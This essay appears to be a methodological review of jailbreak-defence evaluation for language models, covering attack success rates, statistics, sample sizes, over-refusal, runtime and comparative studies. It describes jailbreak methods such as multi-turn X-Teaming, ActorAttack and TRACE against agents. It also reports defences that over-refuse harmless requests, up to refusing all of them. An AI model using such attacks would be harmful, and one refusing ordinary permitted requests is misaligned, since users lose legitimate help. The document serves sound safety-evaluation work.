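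*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with a short reminder to think about safety. It reports that the method "blocks 83.3% of jailbreak attempts" on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. That figure is the relative reduction in average ASR over five attacks, which fell from 52.6% to 8.8%. The defended model therefore resists about 91% of attempts, though most readers would conclude from the quoted wording that it resists only 83.3%. The average also hides the higher success rate of PAIR, which still succeeded 26.3% of the time.

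SAFEPATH's other headline claim is that it needs "295.9x less compute" than DirectRefusal, which is safety training with short, fixed refusals. Training took 1.5 minutes instead of 435, a one-time saving of about seven hours for the developer. Jeung and colleagues found that the time to answer a request stayed close to the base model's. After SAFEPATH training, the model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell from 90.4% to 84.0%, slightly below the DirectRefusal model's 86.6%. The SAFEPATH model did better than the DirectRefusal model on two other reasoning tests.

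These papers use "reduction" differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* defines ASR reduction in percentage points, and Zhao, Peng and colleagues describe a fall from 82% to 2% as a reduction of 80%. The same fall would be a reduction of 98% if calculated in the same way as SAFEPATH's 83.3%.

The choice of comparison can matter even more than the choice of measure. *SafeDepth* (2026) presents a way of saving computation by varying how much of the model processes each token. On XSTest, it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.0% for FlexiDepth, an earlier method of the same kind. That is a relative reduction of 67%. The full model, with no computation saved, refused 4.4%, so against that baseline the reduction is 9%. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the difference from FlexiDepth is 20 prompts and the difference from the full model just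 one. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an operator who now runs the full model should expect almost no change in over-refusal. (Anthropic's 40-fold saving in compute depended on the choice of baseline in the same way.)

### Evidence from medicine

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) combined 35 studies of health professionals and the public. On average, people thought a reduction in risk was larger when they saw it in relative rather than absolute terms, and they were more willing to adopt the treatment. The effect on persuasion was substantial, at about two thirds of a standard deviation. Professionals did no better than the public. People understood both kinds of figures about equally well, so the difference in persuasion doesn't seem to come from confusion. None of the studies measured what people went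 on to do.

Doctors are more inclined to prescribe a drug when told that it cuts the risk of death "by 50%" than when the same effect is described as a cut from 2% to 1%, or as one death prevented for every 100 patients who take it, according to research cited in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives an example from breast cancer screening, where a 25% lower risk of dying from the disease meant one fewer death per 1,000 women.

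Giving several measures together seems to help. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), a medical news report, describes a study in which people made the most accurate decisions when they saw death rates, survival rates and the relative reduction together. Doctors were as easily swayed by framing as patients. Clinical trial reporting guidelines accordingly recommend giving both absolute and relative effects, as *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains.

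Many medical papers don't follow this advice. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trial reports followed it. Abstracts follow it even less often. *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* examined 334 abstracts from five leading journals in 2016. Of these, 169 gave only a relative measure, and eight gave both a ratio and a difference.

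A defence paper's abstract presents the same problem, though readers of AI research may react differently from doctors and patients. An operator who reads only "up to 94%" has less information than a doctor who reads "50%", because an "up to" figure is the best of many results.

### What relative figures are good for

Relative figures often carry over better than absolute ones from one group of patients to another. A drug may halve the risk of a heart attack for both high-risk and low-risk patients, while the absolute benefit is much larger for the high-risk ones. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, checked this in 64,929 combined analyses of medical studies. Absolute differences varied more between studies than ratios did in about 40% of the analyses, and varied less in 10% to 15%. They caution that their measures of variation are uncertain.

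ProAct's results show a similar pattern across base models. The largest absolute reduction is more than five times the smallest, while the relative reductions range only from 60% to 94%. An operator could therefore use a relative reduction to make a rough prediction for a new model:

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{the model's own ASR} \times (1 - \text{relative reduction}).$$

If attacks succeed on the operator's model 10% of the time, a 60% relative reduction would bring that rate to 4%. Subtracting ProAct's average absolute reduction of 43 points would give an impossible −33%. Cochrane recommends a similar procedure in medicine, where researchers often combine studies using ratios and then convert the result into an absolute effect for a stated starting risk. When a treatment is meant to prevent something, ratios of the bad outcome tend to be more consistent across studies than ratios of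 its absence, which is a reason to prefer the relative reduction in successful attacks to the relative rise in attacks resisted.

The prediction is much less reliable for a new attack. Averaged over all six models, ProAct's relative reduction was 98% against PAIR but 50% against X-Teaming. The prediction also fails when the number of attempts changes. In the example, a 50% reduction per attempt became 27% over 100 attempts.

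### Why percentages can't be netted

A 50% gain in robustness can't be weighed directly against a 5% loss in accuracy, because the two percentages are shares of different things. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks and a million harmless requests a day. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from 10% to 5%, the service gives 50 fewer harmful answers a day. If the defence also lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%, a relative loss of 5%, the service gives 40,000 more wrong answers a day.

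The defence is then worthwhile only if preventing one harmful answer matters more than preventing 800 wrong ones. That may well be true if the harmful answers help someone build a weapon, but it is probably false if they contain rude jokes. With 100,000 attacks a day, the defence would cause 8 wrong answers for each harmful one it prevents, instead of 800, even though both percentages would be the same.

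Mixing relative and absolute changes can make a trade-off look better or worse. *SAFEPATH* gives its safety gain as a relative reduction but rival methods' accuracy losses in percentage points. Its own accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 6.4 points, or 7% of the original accuracy. But the share of wrong answers rose from 9.6% to 16.0%, a relative increase of 67%. Either the 7% or the 67% could be set beside the 83% reduction in successful attacks, and the method would look better with the 7%. *Improving depiction of benefits and harms* warns that presenting a drug's benefits and harms in different ways is likely to exaggerate one and play down the other.

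### The minimum a claim should state

A paper that makes a claim about robustness should report the ASR with and without the defence, the number of goals tested and the attempts allowed per goal. It should name the baseline, which may be the undefended model or a rival defence, and state whether any change is in percentage points or is a relative reduction. If a figure is an average or the best of several results, the paper should say so and include the worst result. It should also give separate before-and-after figures for over-refusal, accuracy and runtime. SecurityLingua's claim could begin, "Attacks succeeded on 16 of 1,200 goals, compared with 52 for Erase-and-check and 420 with no defence, and the defence added 32 tokens per request."

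*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports as its main result that the share of unsafe responses across the systems tested rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. This is a gap of 7.57 percentage points, or a relative increase of 68%. The gap is 62% smaller than the 19.8 points in the previous version of the benchmark, but MLCommons warns against reading the change as an improvement in safety, because the two versions used different systems, prompts, attacks and judges. Three of the newly tested systems also gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, which lowered the average.

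## How many prompts are needed before a difference counts?

Suppose researchers test two defences on the same 100 harmful goals, with one attempt per goal. Attacks succeed on 10 goals against defence A and on 5 against defence B, so B's ASR is half of A's. The gap is only five goals, and another 100 goals of the same kind might shrink or reverse it.

A 95% confidence interval estimates how far each result could be from the true rate by chance. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is 4.9% to 17.6% for A and 1.6% to 11.3% for B. If A's true rate were 4.9%, 10 or more successes in 100 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 17.6%, 10 or fewer would be equally rare.

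Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to report this kind of uncertainty for language models. The usual formula is simpler than the exact method:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For B, the normal-approximation (CLT) interval is 0.7% to 9.3%, which is too low at both ends. If no attack succeeds, the interval has zero width, as if the defence were certainly perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations with 100 questions that these "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller sets. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take one line of code. The exact interval is safe but slightly wider than necessary.

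### Comparing two defences on the same goals

The intervals for A and B overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the defences differ, because each interval ignores the other defence's results. Some goals are hard for an attacker to reach whichever defence is in place, and a paired test removes this shared difficulty by comparing the defences goal by goal. Suppose the 100 goals divide like this:

| | B stopped the attack | The attack beat B |
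|---|---|---|
| A stopped the attack | 87 | 3 |
| The attack beat A | 8 | 2 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 11 goals on which the results differ. If the defences were equally good, each of those goals would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 against 3, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{11}{8}+\binom{11}{9}+\binom{11}{10}+\binom{11}{11}}{2^{11}} = \frac{464}{2048} \approx 0.23.$$

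A fall from 10 successful attacks to 5 in 100 goals can't reach the conventional significance threshold of p < 0.05 in this test. The result most favourable to B would be that it stopped five attacks that beat A and failed on no goal that A protected, which gives p = 2/32, or about 0.06.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided test, which detects a change in one direction only and halves these values. A result of 5 against 0 would then pass at 0.03. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results.

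Readers can't run a paired test on published totals, so papers need to include the result for every goal. Ignoring the pairing can waste a lot of information. In a typical case described by Kübler and colleagues, two versions of a model each answer half the questions correctly and differ on a tenth of them. Ignoring the pairing there makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. Some papers still use unpaired tests, including *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences.

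### How many goals a test needs

If the results kept the same proportions, 200 goals would give a split of 16 against 6 and p = 0.052, and 300 goals would give 24 against 9 and p = 0.01. But a new test won't reproduce the proportions exactly, so researchers usually plan for power, the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If δ is the true difference and d the share of goals on which the defences disagree, a two-sided paired test has 80% power with about

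$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

goals. For a five-point difference with 11% disagreement, that is about 340 goals. If every attack that beats B also beats A, the disagreement falls to 5% and about 155 goals are enough. Testing each defence on its own separate goals would take about 435 per defence.

The number of prompts needed grows quickly as successful attacks become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that detecting a fall in ASR from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one. AdvBench's 520 prompts give 22.6% power and HarmBench's 400 give 18.7%, so with either set the test would miss a real drop of this size more than three times in four. Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent. Using the formula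 above with the one-sided 1.645 in place of 1.96, a paired test could need only about 1,200 prompts, but only if the better model never fails on a prompt that the worse one resists.

Detecting a large difference takes far fewer prompts. *GuidedBench* (2025) argues that 200 cases are enough to separate jailbreak methods, because the gaps between them usually exceed ten points. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that its paired tests on 313 prompts could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 10 points, depending on the model. A static set of a few hundred goals can show that a defence has cut the ASR from 60% to 20%, but it will seldom show which of two strong defences is better.

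*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding prompts reduces only the error from chance, not the error from judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that confidence intervals become less reliable as the sample grows if they ignore judge choice and prompt wording.

### When no attack succeeds

A defence that stops every attack in a test may still have an ASR above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

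$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which also gives the $14,000 bound on FAR.AI's leaderboard. No successes in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the ASR. With 100 goals the bound is 3%, so a result of 0% doesn't rule out an ASR of 2%. The rule also applies to over-refusal. A model that refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still refuse up to 1.2% of similar ones.

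A benchmark of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, so Kaur disagrees with people who conclude that clean results are nearly worthless. If a model's true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass the 520-prompt test 59% of the time, and bringing that below 5% would take 2,995 prompts.

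When failures are rare, a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can help more than adding prompts. In an invented example, Kaur considers an expert attack campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A model would have to pass about 4,400 static prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign would break safe models 85% of the time, its failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. To measure the 90% rate, a laboratory needs to run the campaign on a model it already knows to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost none report doing this.

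### Similar prompts count for less

All these calculations assume that each prompt gives independent information. Test sets often contain several wordings of one request, or many requests in one template, and a defence that stops one of them will probably stop the others. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

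Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose a set of 500 prompts contains 50 requests, each worded in ten ways.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the effective sample size. Deleting near-duplicates only partly solves this. *The Instability of Safety* filtered out prompts with nearly identical text, keeping 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, but requests about the same subject in different words would have passed the filter.

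Kaur warns that the formula is approximate and shouldn't be used to compute an exact interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions. For the set above, a program would draw 50 requests at random with replacement, keep all ten wordings of each together, recalculate the ASR, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the ASR varies. With few groups, even corrected intervals can be too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was accurate at every sample size.

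Adaptive attacks are an extreme case. Kaur would count a hundred messages from one expert, each based on the reply to the last, as a single trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different expert or random seed.

### More answers, more prompts or more training runs

Asking the same question ten times isn't the same as asking ten questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to each question. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

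$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right),$$

so extra answers shrink only the second term. Suppose a defence always fails on 10 of 100 goals and never on the rest. Its ASR has a standard error of 3 points, and more answers to the same goals won't change that. If it instead fails 10% of the time on every goal, ten answers per goal cut the standard error to about 1 point.

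Wang estimates that two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test with one answer per question. Pairing the models' results by question or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

*The Instability of Safety* found that 18% to 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, received different refusal verdicts across 20 combinations of temperature and seed. It recommends sampling one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

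Researchers have to keep track of whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which describes 328 prompts with five answers each and reports that four prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 prompts gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing by all 1,640 answers would give a much lower rate, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so nobody can calculate the rate per answer.

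The right interval also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The US standards agency NIST, announcing that work in *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the population. Attackers aren't limited to the goals in a benchmark, so a claim about a defence usually needs the interval for the population, which is wider.

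A training method can work better in one run than in the next, and testing a single run with more prompts or more answers can't show how much the results vary. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. If two training defences are each run only once, a nine-point difference between them could come from random variation in training.

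Models trained the same way can differ in which jailbreak works best on them, especially if they start from different base models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made 150 small models by applying the same safety training to each of 75 pretraining runs twice, with different seeds. When only the safety-training seed changed, the most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the same in 67% of model pairs. When the pretraining seed changed too, it stayed the same in 27%. A claim about a training method therefore needs several training runs, ideally on several base models, with results reported for each.

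### Picking the best result

Suppose ten defences all have a true ASR of 10%, and researchers test each one on its own set of 100 goals. On average, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 5.7%. Researchers who reported only this result could claim to have nearly halved the ASR, although all ten defences are equally good. Using the same goals for all ten reduces this effect, because a hard set of goals lowers every measured rate together, but usually doesn't eliminate it. The same happens when researchers try ten steering strengths, safety prompts or seeds and publish only the best result.

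Picking the most successful attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the highest rate measured on 100 goals will average nearly 15%. The worst-case ASR in an adaptive test is such a maximum, so a defence tested against twenty attacks has more chances to score badly by luck than one tested against five. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) points out that many papers test an attack at only a few of its settings, though success varies widely between them, and recommends reporting the spread.

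The bias is also large enough to matter on general benchmarks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. The estimate was 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

The simplest remedy is to use one set of goals to choose each defence's best setting and the strongest attack on it, then report only the results on another set. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate version. They fix a shortlist of candidates after tuning, then split a separate set of questions many times, using one part to choose a winner and the other to score it. In their experiments, reporting the winner's original score could change the conclusion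 about whether tuning had helped. Splitting a small set leaves fewer goals for the final measurement, which widens the interval, so studies that try many options need more goals to begin with.

Comparing many defences also produces false differences. Ten defences make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a 5% threshold would flag about two pairs on average. One strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.001 here. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to several models. *evalci* (2026), a free program, runs paired tests and corrections for many comparisons.

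Kaur recommends that laboratories publish their plans before testing and that independent bodies keep some prompts secret. For a comparison of defences, the plan could name the main attack, the judge, the number of attempts, the over-refusal rate at which to match the defences, the statistical test and the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers can still explore other results if they label them exploratory.

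### Showing that nothing was lost

Defence papers often report no loss of ordinary accuracy. *Beyond Creed* (2026), for example, reports that its safest fine-tuning method doesn't sacrifice capability, because the method scored within 0.24 points of the best result on one knowledge test and within 0.68 on another. These comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so they wouldn't reveal a loss that all of them shared.

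A small test can miss a real loss as well as a real gain, yet other papers find no significant change and conclude that there was none. The table shows a hypothetical defence that lowers accuracy by one percentage point, tested on 500 questions and on 5,000.

| | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong before, right after | 15 | 150 |
| Measured loss | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
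| McNemar's test | p = 0.50 | p = 0.009 |
| 90% interval for the loss | −0.9 to 2.9 points | 0.4 to 1.6 points |

To support a claim of no meaningful loss, researchers should decide how much loss they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit is 2 points, the 500-question test doesn't support the claim, because a loss of 2.9 points is still plausible. The 5,000-question test does support it, although it also shows that the loss is real. Comparing the upper end of a 90% interval with the limit leaves a 5% chance of wrongly passing a defence whose true loss is exactly at the limit.

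When a change in either direction would matter, the whole interval around the measured difference has to lie within the tolerated range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) applies this test to methods that make models run faster, with a tolerance fixed in advance. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of prompts. That study used 220 prompts to measure its quality ratings to within 0.11 points, and estimates that measuring them to within 0.05 would take about 1,100.

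The limit for treating a difference as negligible has to be strict enough for the claim it supports. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models but called the results practically equivalent, because no difference exceeded 4.8 points and the limit was 10. That limit would be much too loose for most claims that a defence preserves accuracy. Researchers should also choose the limit before seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026) added a 7-point limit at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were in, so it labels that analysis exploratory.

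Large test sets can detect small losses. Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions and found a significant drop of 0.29 points in a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B. They also reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model, sometimes on different hardware or software, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Some switching is therefore normal and doesn't show that a defence did harm.

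More switching between right and wrong answers can matter even when average accuracy stays the same. In one experiment in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), further training changed average accuracy on four other tasks by only 0.05 points, but 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. An operator whose users depend on particular answers would want to know which ones changed.

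## What do studies that measured all three find?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared a range of defences on robustness, ordinary use and runtime, but each leaves a gap. Zhang and colleagues measured robustness with plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues studied guards but didn't test capability. Xu and colleagues didn't include over-refusal in their set of tests, Security Cube. Mia, Wu and colleagues covered jailbreaks, capability and over-refusal in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, but ran their nine main jailbreaks on only one of their two models.

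| | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Mia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences | 11 | 9 guards in 13 set-ups | 5 | 16 |
| Defended models | Six small open models | Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-4B |
| Harmful tests | Plain requests | 9 attacks | 13 attacks | Plain requests; 9 attacks on Llama |
| Harmless tests | Over-refusal, capability | Over-refusal | Capability | Over-refusal, answer quality |
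| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and Llama Guard, with people settling disagreements | GPT-5-mini |
| Runtime | Tokens, seconds, energy | Seconds, GPU memory | Tokens, seconds, GPU memory | Tokens, seconds |

The three studies that tested jailbreaks used both attacks that rely only on the model's replies and attacks that use its weights. Some of the attacks revise their prompts after each reply, but unlike Nasr and colleagues' study, none of the three designed an attack to beat a particular defence.

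### Refusing harmful requests and refusing everything

Zhang and colleagues sent the harmful requests in XSTest to six models and counted how many each model accepted. Most of the 11 defences made little difference. The models accepted an average of 18.5% of the requests with no defence, 17.7% with Llama Guard and 16.9% with SmoothLLM. The clear exception was Self-Defend, which uses a language model to check each request for harm and lowered average acceptance to 2.3%.

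On Mistral-7B, Self-Defend cut acceptance of harmful requests from 28% to 1% (54 fewer requests) but raised full refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 0.4% to 80.8% (201 more prompts). The tradeoff was better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it stopped 12 more harmful requests and fully refused 31 more safe prompts.

The paper by Zhang and colleagues swaps the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Its percentages fit only the correct numbers, since 80.8% of 250 is 202, while 80.8% of 200 would be 161.6. The error doesn't affect the rates. The paper also describes 1,000 everyday requests from the Open Assistant data set, but its percentages fit about 254. With 254 requests, a refusal rate near 44% is uncertain by about six points either way.

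Mia and colleagues report an even more extreme case. Two of the 16 defences they tested had an ASR of 0%, an over-refusal rate of 100% and an accuracy of 44.44% on XSTest, with both base models. A program that refused all 450 prompts would get the same accuracy, since 200 of them should be refused. The two defences were Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and Robust Aligned, which checks requests with random parts removed.

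Robust Aligned refused every harmless XSTest question but still failed to block some attacks. When Mia and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Llama protected by this defence, one succeeded on 24% of goals.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks give different rankings

The review by Mia and colleagues also shows how much the choice of harmfulness test matters. The table gives some of their results on Llama-3.1-8B. The jailbreak column averages results over nine attacks, each with 50 goals, and the times are for XSTest prompts.

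| Defence | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreaks | Over-refusal | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Self-Eval | 3.5% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
| Self-reminder | 2.0% | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| Paraphrase | 6.5% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
| SmoothLLM | 8.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 s |
| Aligner | 23.8% | 4.2% | 16.4% | 93.5 s |
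| RPO | 6.5% | 10.0% | 57.2% | 149.7 s |

Paraphrasing raised Llama's acceptance of plain harmful requests from 7.5% to 31.5%, but it stopped almost every jailbreak. Rewording probably removes the disguise that a jailbreak depends on and makes a blunt request sound milder. Zhang and colleagues called paraphrasing the least reliable kind of defence because of the rise in acceptance. Their verdict may be fair for plain requests, but it has little bearing on jailbreaks.

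The same problem affects the overall ranking by Mia and colleagues. Their score combines security, usefulness and efficiency, with security measured by XSTest. The undefended Llama model therefore ranks second out of 17, even though a third of the jailbreaks succeeded against it. Only Self-Eval, a safety check by a language model, ranks higher.

SafeProbing, which looks for signs of harm inside the model as it writes, has a better claim to first place on Llama. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 34.0% to 5.1%, added about two seconds to the response time and didn't increase over-refusal. It looks less attractive on Qwen3.5-4B, where it nearly doubled the response time, from 72 to 141 seconds, and raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 7.6%. Nobody ran the nine jailbreaks on that model. Small gaps in the jailbreak column also mean little, since Aligner, for example, allowed only four fewer successful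 jailbreaks than SafeProbing in 450 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues recommend SmoothLLM for settings with many attackers, but their tests included no attacks and so can't support this recommendation. SmoothLLM's results were mediocre in the two studies that tested it under attack.

### Averages under attack

Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks against 13 guard set-ups. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 23.7% with no guard. GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving a verdict, had the lowest average ASR, 13.5%, when it checked prompts. SmoothLLM had the highest, 30.3%, so it seems to make attacks more likely to succeed.

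SmoothLLM's poor average comes almost entirely from one attack. ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns, succeeded 22.7% of the time with no guard and 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM. Across the other eight attacks, SmoothLLM made little difference to the average success rate, which was 23.0% with it and 23.8% with no guard.

The average also hides how badly nearly all the guards did against the strongest attack, X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns and revises the plan as the model replies. It succeeded on 91% of goals with no guard, and on at least 85% with 12 of the 13 set-ups. The exception was GradientCuff, at 64%, which ranked only fourth on average but was the strongest of the 13 against an attacker who can pick the best attack. GradientCuff was also among the slowest, and it blocked 8.3% of the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, more than any other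 guard.

Security Cube used 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and reported each defence's relative reduction in attack success rate. The table shows the unweighted mean of those reductions across the 13 attacks.

| Defence | Reduction, Mistral-7B | Reduction, Llama-3-8B | Extra tokens | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 5.9 GB |
| Circuit Breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0 |
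| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 15.3 GB |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB |
| Self-reminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 0 |

Hidden State Guard, which checks a model's activations, stopped nearly every attempt with most of the attacks. But it lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, a version of ActorAttack, only from about 76% to 52% on Mistral.

Xu and colleagues found that Hidden State Guard reduced accuracy little or not at all on mathematics, logic and question answering. These tests miss most over-refusal, so until someone measures it, Hidden State Guard has a known lead only in robustness. The evidence for Circuit Breakers has the same gap, although the method used no extra tokens or memory and reduced accuracy only slightly.

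ActorAttack's results also differed widely between the two studies. On undefended Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 22.7%, and Xu and colleagues measured 68%. Wang's team sent 600 prepared prompts and counted only responses that received the judge's top score. Xu's team ran the attack from scratch, with up to 20 turns per goal, and used a different judging procedure.

### Attacks on agents

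Mia and colleagues put their defended models inside an agent, a system that plans, uses tools and keeps a memory. An agent can do something harmful before it writes its final answer, and an attack success rate (ASR) measured only on final answers doesn't count that harm.

The study tested three attacks aimed at agents, on what appear to be 52 goals. One of them, TRACE, raised the share of unsafe plans from 26.0% to 91.5%, while harmful final answers went from 13.5% to 11.5%, a difference of one goal. Adding Self-Eval reduced harmful final answers to zero, but 93.6% of the plans were still unsafe. Self-Eval also raised the response time under TRACE from 122 to 503 seconds, whereas it had added less than a second on XSTest.

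Blocking the final answer may be enough for a chatbot, but an agent with access to email or a bank account also needs checks on its plans and actions. A defence's score on final answers is weak evidence of how well it would check plans and actions.

### The perplexity filter as a default

Zhang and colleagues recommend a perplexity filter as a default for general-purpose assistants. In their tests on three models, the filter did not reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or on health, law or mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

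Yet with the filter, all six models fully refused more than 40% of the Open Assistant requests. Such a filter lets through tidy prose like exam questions, but people often type messier text into a chatbot. The advice therefore depends on which harmless test set the operator relies on. For a general-purpose assistant, the Open Assistant requests are much closer to actual use than the exam questions are.

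The token counts may help explain what went wrong. With the filter on, the average Llama prompt grew from 67 to 77 tokens, although the filter adds no text. The most likely explanation is that the filter blocked mainly short requests and the averages cover only the requests it let through. If so, the reported runtime also excludes the blocked requests.

The filter didn't stop many harmful requests either. On Mistral, it blocked one more harmful XSTest request and 28 more harmless ones. Blocking the same share of requests at random would have stopped about six more harmful ones.

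Wang and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their perplexity filter had the fewest false alarms of any guard on OR-Bench, but it let through 95.8% of attack prompts, and the average ASR was 23.9%, compared with 23.7% for no guard. They had set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench, so the filter could catch only text with higher perplexity than that. It blocked 38% of the prompts from GCG, which adds strings of gibberish, and essentially none from the other eight attacks. Zhang and colleagues don't give their threshold, which was presumably much stricter, but neither version looks like a good default.

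### Accuracy losses that need a second look

Some of the accuracy losses that Zhang and colleagues report are probably too large to reflect lost ability. With Llama Guard, Llama's score on law questions fell from 31% to 9%, while its mathematics score stayed at 48%. Llama Guard checks the output, so it can't remove the model's knowledge of law. It may have blocked answers that mention crimes, or the answers may have been marked incorrectly.

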